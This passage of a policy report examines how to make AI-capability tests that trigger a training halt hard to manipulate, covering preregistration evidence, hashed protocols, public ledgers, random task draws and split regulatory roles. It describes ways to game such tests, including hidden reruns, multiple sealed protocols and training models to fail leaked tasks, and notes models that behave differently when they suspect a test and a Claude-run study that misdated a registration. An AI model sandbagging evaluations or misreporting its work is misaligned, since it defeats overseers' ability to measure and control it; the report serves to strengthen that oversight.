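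The protection weakens somewhat if the researcher chooses cleverly, but registering the configuration with the highest score on the current model, or the one that has worked most often so far, still fails at least 60% of the time. The method also doesn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built a true difference into the diary data, a measurement on the next model detected it about as often as a second measurement on the same model did.

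The published scores can be used to calculate a baseline for these rates. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and configuration reached 53%, so a combination picked at random fails about 76% of the time. The hacks failed on the next model 73% of the time, so a configuration that had worked once was about as likely to fail as any other. Luck probably explains much of this. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 hacks reached the 59% that a conventional significance test would require.

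The result was different on the review task, where 12% of all combinations reached the 3% line but 26% of the hacks worked again on the next model. That is only six cases, but it suggests that a real bias can carry over from one model to the next. Registration followed by a fresh measurement is good at stopping someone who has picked a lucky run, but probably less good at stopping someone who has found a method that reliably skews the result.

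### The same idea for a halt trigger

The method of Thomas and colleagues suits rules that halt training, because such rules usually concern a model that nobody has built yet. If a regulator registers the protocol before training begins, the dates prove that nobody ran the test in secret and worked backwards from the score, whereas ordinary registration relies on a signed statement that no data exist. The method also requires waiting for a new model, which typically took about ten days in the experiment, but a halt trigger applies to the developer's next model anyway.

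The analogy fails in one important respect, because a developer has its own model, including unfinished versions, long before release. Thomas and colleagues count from the release date, when every outsider gets the model at once. Registering the test before training stops the developer from designing it around the model, but the developer can still run it on each checkpoint, watch the score approach the threshold, and decide when to stop training or which version to submit.

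It also knows whose model comes next. In the experiment, the next model could come from any of four companies, and that uncertainty helped. When Thomas and colleagues analyzed each company separately, the mitigation rate was at least 50%, though the samples were small.

Their rule for invalid answers would also need to change. If more than half of a model's answers are invalid, the researcher skips it and waits for another model, as happened with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on both tasks. That is sensible when the model is only a research tool, but under a halt trigger it would exempt any model that refused to answer.

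Finally, a developer who wants to avoid a halt has to hide a real ability rather than invent a false one. The small computing budget in the last section's example would also limit the next model, and probably the one after that.

### How many AI evaluations are registered

Nobody has a reliable count of how many AI tests are registered in advance. The registration field is empty for all 635 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues surveyed, but this is limited evidence because their tool is designed to leave out decisions made before a run, and their database is a growing community collection, not a census. The empty field shows that people who publish AI test results don't attach a registration, though some of them may have one.

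Outsiders often couldn't check a registration. *Frontier Lag* audited academic papers that test language models and found that only 18.4% of those available in full text give the date of the test. Without that date, a reader can't tell whether the registration came first. Among the papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% state whether it was on.

Registration can stay rare long after researchers learn about it. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research that links brain measurements to psychological traits, found a registration in 26 of 515 studies (5%).

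### Whether results change

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had registered before publication, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, all of which had registered before publication, two did.

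Kaplan and Irvin also found a clue to why fewer of the later trials succeeded. Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, compared with 57% of the earlier trials. The exact figure depends on whether those 12 include the two that succeeded anyway.

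The drop is consistent with registration having taken away the choice of outcome, but Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused it. They could largely rule out tougher comparisons as the cause, because about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo. They couldn't rule out better routine heart care, which leaves a new drug less to improve. The institute also took a larger part in designing the later trials.

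The timing of registration raises a further doubt, because the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so many of them must have registered after work had begun. Late registration can still restrain researchers if nobody has seen the outcomes, as can be the case for years in a long trial. An AI benchmark produces a score within hours, so late registration would restrain its testers much less.

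Psychology has a stricter version of registration, the registered report. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Anne Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports with ordinary psychology articles in 2021. Toth and colleagues also compared registered and unregistered work, as did Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, but both grouped registered reports with ordinary registered studies. In all three comparisons, as in the heart trials and the brain research, registered work had fewer positive results.

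| Comparison | Field | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin | Heart trials, from 2000 and before | 8% | 57% |
| Scheel and colleagues | Psychology, registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Psychology, both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Psychology, both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | Brain research | 81% | 97% |

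The rows define a positive result differently, so the gaps matter more than the levels. But the gaps may partly reflect who registers and what they study. To address this, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same year in *Preregistration in practice* (2023). They excluded registered reports and tried to count every hypothesis in each study.

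Van den Akker and colleagues did not find that registered studies had a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors than unregistered ones. The registered studies did have larger samples, and more of them included a calculation of how many participants they needed. Vaccaro cites van den Akker and colleagues among the evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results (failures to find an effect), but their comparison supports neither claim.

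One explanation for the conflict is that registered reports work mainly through the journal's promise to publish. Null results that would otherwise go unpublished then appear, so the share of positive results falls even if researchers are no more honest. If so, the useful part for a halt trigger would be a duty to release the result and act on it, whatever it is. However, Schäfer and Schwarz found only slightly smaller effects in registered reports than in ordinary registered studies, with average correlations of 0.18 and 0.22 respectively. The difference was not significant, but they had just 16 registered reports.

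The other explanation is that ordinary registrations leave too much open, and evidence from economics supports it. Abel Brodeur and colleagues, in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), gathered 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered trials, but registered trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. A registry entry can show that a study exists while leaving the whole analysis undecided. The equivalent for a threshold test would be registering the name of the benchmark without the budget, the scoring or the trigger score.

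### Whether people follow their plans

Many countries require clinical trials to register, and the leading medical journals have promised to enforce accurate reporting. To check how well this works, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, took all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each article with the registered outcomes. They accepted any change that the article declared, whatever the reason.

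Even by that generous standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, about five per trial. Researchers had declared only about 14% of all their new outcomes.

The figure of 58 overstates the problem for a halt trigger, which depends on a single verdict. Most of the discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes, and a main outcome was missing from 13 of the 67 trials (19%). That is still a high failure rate for patient research that must by law be registered. Goldacre and colleagues also cite eight earlier studies of the direction of such switches, which favoured a significant result in about half of the trials.

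AI research has a few documented lapses of its own. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a machine-learning study, registered an embargo on evaluating any model until all 60 had finished training, but the software evaluated each one as it finished. The researchers had therefore seen outcomes before they corrected an error in a denominator and issued the verdict. They disclosed this and reported that they did not change the scientific protocol in response to what they had seen, but the embargo no longer provided the protection they had planned.

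A worse lapse appears in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a set of studies that Anthropic's Claude designed, ran and wrote up under a human author's direction. One analysis was registered a day after Claude had computed the result, in a document that claimed the registration came first. The author has since withdrawn that document and disclosed the error. Registration templates are meant to deter this kind of false attestation, and the paper does not establish whether it was a mistake. The result was already in the project's repository, so the false claim could be detected by comparing dates.

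Thomas and colleagues also departed slightly from their registration. It did not list GPT 5.4 among the models they had already tried, and they added that model later "for completeness". All seven hacks in their headline test come from GPT 5.4. If they had used its predecessor, GPT 5.3 Chat, instead, the published scores would give five failures out of five rather than six out of seven. The addition therefore made their result slightly less flattering, and readers can work this out only because they published every score.

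### Whether anyone notices

Goldacre and colleagues also sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected all 31 letters sent to them. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days.

*The New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if the main results stayed the same. The journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes, but some of their editors didn't appear to understand it. *The New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record of the five journals, with 27 of 28 main outcomes correctly reported. But it also judged its own articles,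 and there was no higher body to appeal to.

In most research, nobody writes a letter pointing out departures from the registered plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence that such departures are common across several fields and that authors often don't disclose them. In one survey of reviewers for medical journals, 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. A study of the *PLOS* journals suggests that very few editors and reviewers engage with registrations at all. Cummins and colleagues attribute this to workload, since comparing a plan with an article is slow and reviewers are unpaid and already overworked. They add that some authors may not know they have departed from their own plan.

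They propose software that makes the comparison take less effort. The user chooses what to compare, such as sample size or main outcome. The program finds the most relevant passages in both documents, and a language model judges whether they agree. The program shows the exact text behind each judgement so the user can check it. They are still evaluating the tool's accuracy, so a person should review its verdict on a halt test.

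Workload is a poor excuse for not checking a test against its registration when the result can trigger a halt. *COMPare* took between one and seven hours to check each trial. A threshold test has a longer protocol and far more logs, but there would be only a handful of tests a year, and a halt could cost a developer billions. A regulator can afford to pay someone to spend a week checking. Journals have mostly had no one whose job was to check papers against registrations.

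### What makes a registration bind

To bind, a registration must first be detailed. Cummins and colleagues note that many registrations are too vague for anyone to depart from them, so perfect compliance may only mean that the plan was too vague to violate. Thomas and colleagues suggest wording one item so that a third party who reads the registration can decide whether any new model qualifies. This is a good test for every field of a protocol. For example, "two million tokens per task" is specific enough to pass, but "appropriate elicitation" is not.

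The registry must also prevent an evaluator from depositing many detailed plans and later revealing only the one that worked. AsPredicted, a registry that many psychologists use, flags and blocks near-duplicates. For a halt trigger, a regulator could allow one live registration per test.

Detail in a plan achieves little unless someone compares the plan with the report. That person also needs the complete logs, because an evaluator who has hidden 19 runs will write a report that matches the plan. The person should come from outside the body that publishes the result, given how the journals treated letters about their own articles.

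The last requirement is a penalty for cheating, and a weak penalty is nearly useless. In the earlier example, an evaluator who secretly ran the test 20 times and reported the lowest score avoided the halt about 75% of the time, against 7% for an honest test. If the only penalty for getting caught is an honest repeat, cheating is still the better strategy however good the inspectors are, because the worst outcome is the test the evaluator should have run in the first place.

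A tougher rule would treat the threshold as reached whenever an inspector finds an unexplained deviation. An evaluator would still gain from cheating unless inspectors caught it more than about nine times in ten. If they inspected one test in three, roughly the share of medical reviewers who had opened a registry entry, and caught all the cheating in those tests, cheating would still prevent the halt half the time. Either inspection has to be close to certain, or the penalty has to be worse for the evaluator than the halt.

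The penalty should apply to deviations the evaluator does not declare. Software breaks embargoes by accident, and plans contain errors that nobody spots until the test is running. If a declared mistake brings the same penalty as a hidden one, evaluators will have less reason to declare their mistakes, and inspectors will lose their easiest source of information.

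## Committing to a test without revealing it

A protocol must be detailed to bind the evaluator, but if the registered tasks are public, a developer that wants to avoid a halt can train its model to fail them while keeping its other abilities. Keeping the protocol secret prevents this, but then the evaluator can change it unnoticed. Sealed registration tries to solve both problems. The evaluator keeps the text secret until the test is over, but commits to it beforehand in a way that lets anyone check afterwards that it wasn't changed.

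### Volkswagen and the published driving cycle

American emissions tests put every manufacturer's cars on rollers in a laboratory and run them through the same public schedule of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that compared the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure with the test's pattern. On rollers, for example, the wheels spin while the steering wheel hardly moves. When the pattern matched, the software ran the emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation to the company.

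The official test did not catch this. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit 15 to 35 times over and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Yet the Volkswagens passed in the laboratory of California's air regulator. Volkswagen offered a software update, and when the regulator checked it by repeating one phase of the standard test, nitrogen oxide levels rose with each repetition. The company admitted the deception after regulators refused to approve its next year's models without an explanation.

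The Environmental Protection Agency then told manufacturers that it might test any car on driving cycles it had not announced. The European Union added a road test, in which traffic and weather make every drive different. Both kept the pollution limit public and made only the drive unpredictable.

An AI developer could train a model to recognise a particular test, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to do. A model may also suspect a test without anyone having planned it, and that suspicion can affect its behaviour. Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses this finding and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or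 in which direction.

The 43% figure comes from an audit of conduct, so it doesn't show a model hiding an ability. It does point to a limit of sealing, which can hide the tasks but not the fact that a test is under way. A model that holds back whenever it suspects a test will do so on sealed tasks too. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might catch this, but the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

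### How much of its stress test the Fed publishes

The US Federal Reserve has faced the same conflict for more than a decade. Each year it calculates what an imaginary recession would do to the largest banks and uses the results to help set how much capital each bank must hold. A bank would like to see early both the scenario, which describes the recession, and the models, which estimate the resulting losses.

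The main argument for secrecy is that a bank that knows the Fed's models can buy more of the assets whose risk they underestimate. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, added in a 2013 speech that banks might copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, which would give the whole system the same blind spots.

Banks replied that they couldn't plan for or challenge a number without seeing how it was produced. According to Hintze (2026), a 2024 lawsuit alleged that the Fed's opaque models produced volatile results, and some Fed governors had also pressed for disclosure. The Federal Reserve (2025) released its models and draft 2026 scenarios for public comment in October 2025.

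The board made the change permanent on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, in Chinese, describes the rules more fully. The Fed will invite comment every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's last two results. It expects these changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

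Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that openness gives the public more assurance that a bank's capital requirement reflects its risks. Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the reform would significantly weaken the test and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, would keep the test as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses but stop using it to set capital requirements.

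The two sides are partly arguing about different parts of the test, the models and the scenario. The Fed reuses its models from year to year, so an error in them can last until an outsider finds it, which is a good reason to publish them. A scenario is used for only one year, and the main concern is whether banks see it before their balance sheets are fixed. The Fed used to publish its scenario in February and apply it to balance sheets from the previous 31 December, which banks could no longer change. For the 2026 test, it published the draft in October 2025, more than two months before the balance-sheet date. A bank that read about a crash in office prices had time to sell some of its office loans. The new rules also adjust the test calendar, and a calendar that used balance sheets from before the draft's publication would remove that opportunity.

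A threshold test can follow the same order, with the developer fixing the model before learning the tasks. This matters more than it does at the Fed, because retraining a model to fail 200 known tasks is far easier than rebuilding a bank's balance sheet, and the penalty for a high score is a halt.

### Sealing a protocol with a hash

The evaluator can prove that a secret protocol existed on a certain day, and has not changed since, by publishing a hash of it, as a developer can for a secret model file. With H standing for the hash function, the evaluator picks a random number r, calculates

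c = H(protocol, r)

and publishes c before the test. After the test the evaluator publishes the protocol and r, which is called opening the commitment. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives c.

A good commitment is binding, meaning the evaluator can't find a different protocol that also fits c, and hiding, meaning nobody can work out the protocol from c.

A toy version with small numbers shows both. Suppose the only secret is the trigger score, 100, and the random number is 7391. The toy function joins them into 1,007,391, squares that, divides by 9,973 and keeps the remainder, 3951, which the evaluator publishes. After the test, the evaluator reveals 100 and 7391, and a reader can check with a calculator that they produce 3951.

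The random number hides the trigger score. Without it, the evaluator would square 100 and publish the remainder, 27. A developer could quickly try all the scores from 0 to 200 and find that only 100 gives 27. With the random number, other scores can also give the published 3951. A trigger score of 114 with the random number 7013 does, so a developer who sees only 3951 can't tell whether the trigger score is 100 or 114.

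The same coincidence means the commitment is not binding, because an evaluator who regretted the score of 100 could announce 114 and 7013 instead and still pass the check. Real hash functions make such matches too hard to find by producing much longer outputs. SHA-256, a common one, outputs 256 binary digits, so finding two protocols with the same hash would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

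This estimate assumes that nobody has found a shortcut, but people have found shortcuts for older functions. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published an MD5 hash that they said was of their prediction for the next US presidential election. They had prepared twelve documents with that same hash, each naming a different winner, to show that MD5 was no longer safe. A regulator that relies on hashes needs a plan for replacing the hash function.

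AI researchers already use hashes to prevent changes to a test, though not always to keep it secret. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, locked the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts for a test of physics reasoning before collecting any data. The file's header contains the SHA-256 hash, and a program recalculates it whenever somebody tries to save a change to the project. If one character differs, the program rejects the change.

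Zhang says the aim is to make such drift "impossible rather than merely discouraged", which is a little too strong. The text and its hash sit in the same repository, so an owner could replace both. The version history would normally reveal the change, but an owner can rewrite that too. The lock becomes reliable once someone else holds a copy of the hash.

### Ten sealed protocols

An evaluator can easily cheat even with a perfect hash. They write ten protocols that differ only in the trigger score, which ranges from 95 to 140 successes out of 200 in steps of five, and post the hash of each in a different place. The hashes look like random strings, so nobody can tell that they concern the same test, and the evaluator can later reveal only the protocol that suits the result.

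The evaluator then runs the test once, honestly, and the model solves 112 tasks. The evaluator can open the protocol with a trigger of 115 to let training continue, or the one with a trigger of 110 to halt it. Either way, the hash matches, the date is right and the logs are complete. A trigger of 115 doesn't look odd, because one respectable decision rule sets it at 114. A model with a true success rate of 55% should set off a trigger of 100 about 93% of the time, but with ten sealed protocols to choose from, the evaluator can almost always report that the model fell short.

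This is worse than rerunning the test. If someone ran the test ten times independently and reported only the lowest score, that score would fall below the threshold about half the time, and they would have to hide the other nine runs. Sealing ten protocols takes a fraction of a second of computing and leaves nothing in the test records.

The remedy is a public ledger in which every sealed protocol gets the next number. Each line holds the number, the date, the name of the test, the hash of the protocol and a hash of the previous line. If the ledger's operator deletes or alters line 41, the hash in line 42 no longer matches, and fixing it would require recalculating every later line. Several institutions should keep copies, since an operator with the only copy could do this undetected.

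Two rules then prevent the ten-envelope trick. First, only commitments in the ledger count, and each test can have only one live entry. Second, the evaluator must open every entry by a fixed date, whether or not anyone used it. Zhang's practice suggests how to handle honest corrections. A researcher who finds a flaw leaves the old file in place, creates a new version with its own hash, and flags the change in any results that rely on it. In a ledger, the correction would be a new entry that refers to the old one, and it would have to be added before the test starts.

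An evaluator may still refuse to open an entry, or say that the random number is lost. If the developer is testing its own model, the regulator can treat an unopened entry as if the model had crossed the threshold. But the same penalty would let an outside evaluator who wants a halt cause one by losing the number. The ledger therefore works best when someone else also holds a copy of the text and the random number.

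### Drawing the tasks after the model is fixed

Sealing stops an evaluator from changing the tasks later, but the evaluator still picks them. Drawing the tasks at random from a large sealed bank removes that choice. The draw needs a number that nobody can predict or influence. A randomness beacon, which is a public service that issues random numbers at set times and keeps a record of them all, supplies one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a beacon that issues a number every minute.

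With a bank of 2,000 tasks and a test of 200, the draw could go like this:

1. Before training begins, the body that builds the bank numbers the tasks, seals each with its own random number and enters the 2,000 hashes in the ledger. Separate seals make it possible to open 200 tasks later and keep 1,800 closed.
2. The evaluator registers the rest of the protocol, including the name of the beacon, the rule for the draw and the moment that counts, such as the first number after noon on the day after the developer submits its model.
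3. When the model is ready, the developer enters a hash of the model file and of the software that runs it.
4. The beacon issues its number. Anyone can now calculate H(beacon number, task number) for each task from 1 to 2,000. The test consists of the 200 tasks with the lowest results.
5. The builder hands those tasks and their random numbers to the evaluator, who checks them against the ledger and runs the test. After the verdict the evaluator publishes them.

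The builder can't place easy or hard tasks where they will be drawn, because the hashes fixed every task before the beacon number existed. The developer can't adjust the model to the draw, because its hash fixed the model a day earlier. The evaluator can't wait for a convenient number, because the protocol specifies which one counts. However, the developer still chooses which version to submit, and its hash doesn't prove that it submitted the strongest one.

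Whoever runs the beacon could still cheat by preparing the number in advance. Some beacons, such as drand, spread the work over several organisations so that no single one can produce the number. The two sides can also protect themselves by each sealing a secret number beforehand. Both open their numbers after the beacon publishes its own, and the draw uses a hash of all three. The draw is fair if at least one of the three numbers is honestly chosen and unpredictable, provided that the side that opens last can't back out when it dislikes the outcome. Here, too, it helps if someone else holds a spare copy of each secret number.

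Luck can still affect the result. If the model always solves the same 1,100 of the 2,000 tasks and always fails the rest, a fair draw will contain fewer than 100 solvable tasks about 6% of the time. That is close to the 7% risk already present in an honest single run.

Each test also uses up tasks in the bank. The test usually has to run on the developer's own servers, so the regulator should assume that the developer knows every task afterwards. At 200 tasks per test, the bank lasts for ten tests, or five if each has a confirmation run on fresh tasks.

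### Escrow

More simply, the evaluator can commit to a protocol without mathematics by giving it to a third party, such as a notary, a court or a national archive, which records the date, keeps the text secret and releases it after the test. A research registry that keeps a plan hidden until the study ends provides much the same service.

Escrow has some advantages over a bare hash. The custodian can refuse a blank or unreadable document, whereas the hash of an empty page looks like any other hash. The custodian can also count how many protocols an evaluator has deposited, and can publish the text even if the evaluator would rather not. But escrow requires trusting the custodian not to leak the text, lose it, or swap it for another at a friend's request.

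Each method makes up for weaknesses in the other. If the evaluator publishes the hash and leaves the text and the random number in escrow, the custodian can't swap the text unnoticed and the evaluator can't withhold it later. Only the risk of a leak remains. Using both takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to rely on either method alone for a halt trigger.

### Who holds the secret

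Sealing a protocol prevents anyone from rewriting it after the scores are in, but the public can't read it until the evaluator opens it after the test. If the protocol sets a computing budget too small for the model to show its ability, training may have continued for weeks by the time the public finds out.

The few people who know the tasks also gain some of the discretion. Suppose an employee leaks 200 of the 2,000 tasks and the developer trains its model to fail them. About 20 of them will turn up in the draw. The model's success rate on the test falls from 55% to 49.5%, and its chance of missing the threshold rises from 7% to about 53%. The regulator should give few people access and record who opened which task.

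Whoever builds the task bank gains more power over the result. If the model can solve only 47% of the tasks in the bank, the test misses the threshold 78% of the time, as often as it did with the small computing budget, whatever number the beacon issues. This can happen even if the builder is honest, because tasks that suit automatic marking may leave out the part of an attack the model is best at.

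The most serious objection to sealing is that outsiders can't criticise a protocol they haven't seen. Public comment is the main protection against an evaluator exactly following a weak protocol, and a fully sealed registration removes it. The Fed's critics successfully made essentially this argument about its models.

The solution is to publish the method and keep only the tasks secret. Publishing the number of attempts, the permitted tools, the marking method and the trigger score gives the developer little advantage, and it lets outside experts object to a small budget or a lax decision rule while there is still time to change it. The evaluator can also describe the task bank without revealing the tasks, by publishing the skills it covers, the share of tasks for each skill, the time that human experts needed and a few dozen sample tasks that will never count towards a result.

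Publishing the method could help the developer game the test. If it knows that the budget is two million tokens per task, it could train a model that needs three million to show its full ability. That would also make the product slower and more expensive for customers, and an exploratory run with a larger budget would expose it. Sealing the budget as well would protect against this unlikely trick, but it would hide the detail that makes a weak protocol easiest to spot.

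The public cannot judge the quality of the tasks until the test is over. Before then, a small panel of outside specialists could read a random sample under a duty of secrecy, although each reader adds to the risk of a leak. Everyone else can judge the builder's work from the 200 tasks published after each test. If those tasks turn out to be poor, the regulator needs the power to draw a new test from a better bank and halt the training, even at that late stage.

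## Splitting test design, execution and certification

Under separation of duties, one body would design the threshold test, another would run it, and a third would certify the result. A regulator that can reject a poor task bank and order a new test should not have built the bank, because it would be judging its own work. Separation of duties comes from accounting, where it depends on a condition that dividing a test among three bodies doesn't automatically meet.

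### The counter-roll

Mepham (1986), in *Accounting control*, traces the word "control" to the "counter-roll", a duplicate record that medieval officials used to validate the entries on the main roll. In the Exchequer, the English royal treasury, a person who owed money paid it to a teller, who wrote the sum on parchment and dropped it down a pipe to another room. There one official cut notches for the sum into a wooden stick, and another entered it in a book. After checking that the two agreed, officials split the stick, gave one half to the payer as a receipt and kept the other. The office that worked out what people owed was separate from the office that took their money. Mepham quotes an eighteenth-century judge, Geoffrey Gilbert, who explained that an office that did both could agree with the payer to charge less than was due.

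Modern rules keep the same division. In its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, tells managers at federal agencies to consider separating authority, custody and accounting. For example, one employee approves a payment, another holds the money and a third records it. GAO concedes that this can't prevent all fraud, because employees can collude.

Splitting the three duties also does little to restrain a person in charge of all of them. *Internal control* (Hay, 1993) describes a 1987 US commission report on fraudulent company accounts. In some cases, management directly controlled the transactions, which were entirely outside the system of checks. Splitting test design, execution and certification among three departments of one AI developer would have the same weakness.

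The Exchequer's officials could catch a false entry because they had two records of the same sum. Designing, running and certifying a test produce three different things, which can't be checked against each other. The server operator's separate count of runs would provide a second record to compare with the evaluator's. Mepham adds that the two records must use a common basis. If the evaluator counts attempts at a task and the server operator counts calls to the model, a missing run will be hard to find.

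### What each role knows

The eight choices from the start of the report could be divided like this:

| | Designer | Executor | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives | The legal threshold, a description of the harm, older models for pilots | The model, the protocol, the drawn tasks | Coded answers, all logs, the server's count of runs |
| Hands on | Sealed tasks, marking rules, decision rule | Coded answers, all logs, a list of deviations | The verdict and the reasons for it |
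| Holds | Tasks (3), decision rule (7), minimum effort (part of 4), rules for version, timing, scoring and exclusions (1, 2, 5, 6) | Elicitation above the minimum (4) | Disputed scores and exclusions (5, 6), the declaration (8) |
| Must not know | Any score of the model under test | Marks on the final tasks before the logs are frozen | The developer's name, and the running total while settling disputes |

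The developer keeps some control over choices 1 and 2, because only the developer knows every model it has. The designer can write a rule, such as testing whichever model scores highest on the developer's own capability index, and the executor can use the training records to check whether the developer followed it.

The designer develops the tasks on older models so that it can't fit them to the new one. The executor knows the trigger score, which is public, but if it can't see the marks, it has less reason to investigate a crash in one run and ignore one in another. This protection is partial, because an executor watching a model break into a test server can see that the attempt succeeded.

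Suppose a model has solved 98 of 200 tasks, another 12 ended in a crash, and 100 successes would halt the training. The certifier has to decide whether the model caused the crashes, in which case they count as failures, or the software did, in which case the executor repeats those tasks. A model that solves about half its tasks will almost certainly solve at least two of the 12 on a second try. A certifier who knows the total therefore knows that blaming the software will almost certainly halt the training. Showing the certifier only the crash logs keeps that knowledge from influencing the decision.

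Hiding the developer's name is harder, because only a few companies build models near such a threshold and a specialist might recognise a model by its writing. The executor could also run three released models on the same tasks and send the certifier four coded sets of answers. The certifier would rule on all four before learning which set came from the model being tested. Outsiders could then check the certifier by testing its rulings on the released models. The extra runs would roughly quadruple the computing cost, but that is small compared with the harm of a wrong verdict.

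### When dividing a regulator makes collusion harder

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives the main theoretical case for splitting duties. It assumes that regulators are self-interested and may make private deals with the firm they regulate. In its model, splitting the regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several such regulators reduces each one's discretion and makes collusion cheaper for the public to prevent.

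For example, suppose that hiding one piece of evidence is worth $10 million to a developer if nobody else has found anything, but only $4 million if another regulator has evidence that will delay the training anyway. A single regulator holding all the evidence knows which case applies and can demand $10 million in the first. A regulator who sees only one piece doesn't know, so it can't ask for more than $4 million if it wants to be sure the developer will accept. A reward of slightly more than $4 million for honest reporting would then exceed the bribe, while a single regulator would need a reward of more than $10 million.

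The result depends on the regulators making "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its private circumstances. A bolder regulator could demand $10 million and risk a refusal. Safe offers are a reasonable assumption where a rejected bribe leaves a witness, but less so where the deal is a hint about a future job. In the example, the result also requires that neither regulator knows what evidence the other has. If the executor and certifier share an office or swap staff, they can set a joint price for their silence. The table's last row matters for this reason as well as for preventing bias.

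A regulator can be captured without making any deal with the developer. An overworked regulator who copies the developer's analysis saves effort and delivers a report on time, and both sides are content. Dividing the work among several bodies may make this worse, because each can assume that another has checked the analysis.

Splitting a job differs from having several bodies do the same job. *The regulation of interdependent markets* describes an earlier model by Martimort in which duplicating self-interested regulators can also improve welfare. Simple arithmetic shows an advantage of duplication for a halt trigger.

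### Three bodies, each captured one time in ten

A body is captured if it will tilt the result to prevent a halt. If a single body designs, runs and certifies the test, and has a 10% chance of being captured, it will block a deserved halt 10% of the time. Suppose instead that three bodies each take one of these roles, and each has an independent 10% chance of being captured.

Suppose the people who design, run and certify the test each have an independent 10% chance of being dishonest. If any one of them can block the halt that the test should trigger, the chance that it is blocked is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If two of the three must agree to block it, the chance is 2.8%. If all three must agree, it is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

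Splitting a test into stages produces the 27% case. A captured designer can set unsuitable tasks, a captured executor can put little effort into the prompts, and a captured certifier can find a reason to exclude the awkward runs. Because any one of them can do this alone, a plain three-way split is nearly three times as easy to block as a single body.

The roles have to check one another for the split to help. Suppose an honest body notices a captured body's tilt with probability d, and noticing it is enough to save the halt. If one body is captured, two honest bodies can catch it. If two are captured, one honest body has two tilts to catch. Either way a block succeeds only if two chances of detection both fail, which gives

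chance of a blocked halt = 0.27 × (1 − d)² + 0.001

The chance is about 2.5% with d at 70% and about 6.9% with d at 50%. If d is below roughly 40%, the three bodies do worse than one.

Detection at that level takes some effort. A checker who repeats 50 of the tasks gets a score with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and could easily miss an executor who has lowered the score by five. Comparing the two runs task by task would help, as would reading the prompts. The certifier also needs all the logs to check the executor's work, and the executor needs a channel for complaints about the tasks.

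If any one of the three bodies could order a halt, and each independently had a 10% chance of wanting one regardless of the evidence, the risk of a wrongful halt would be about 27%. A better rule would let each body demand a second test, with fresh tasks and a different team. A captured body then couldn't quietly suppress the result, and a body too eager for a halt could only force another test.

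### One funder behind three bodies

All these figures hold only if the bodies fail independently. If the same company pays all three, a single threat to withdraw the money can put pressure on all of them at once.

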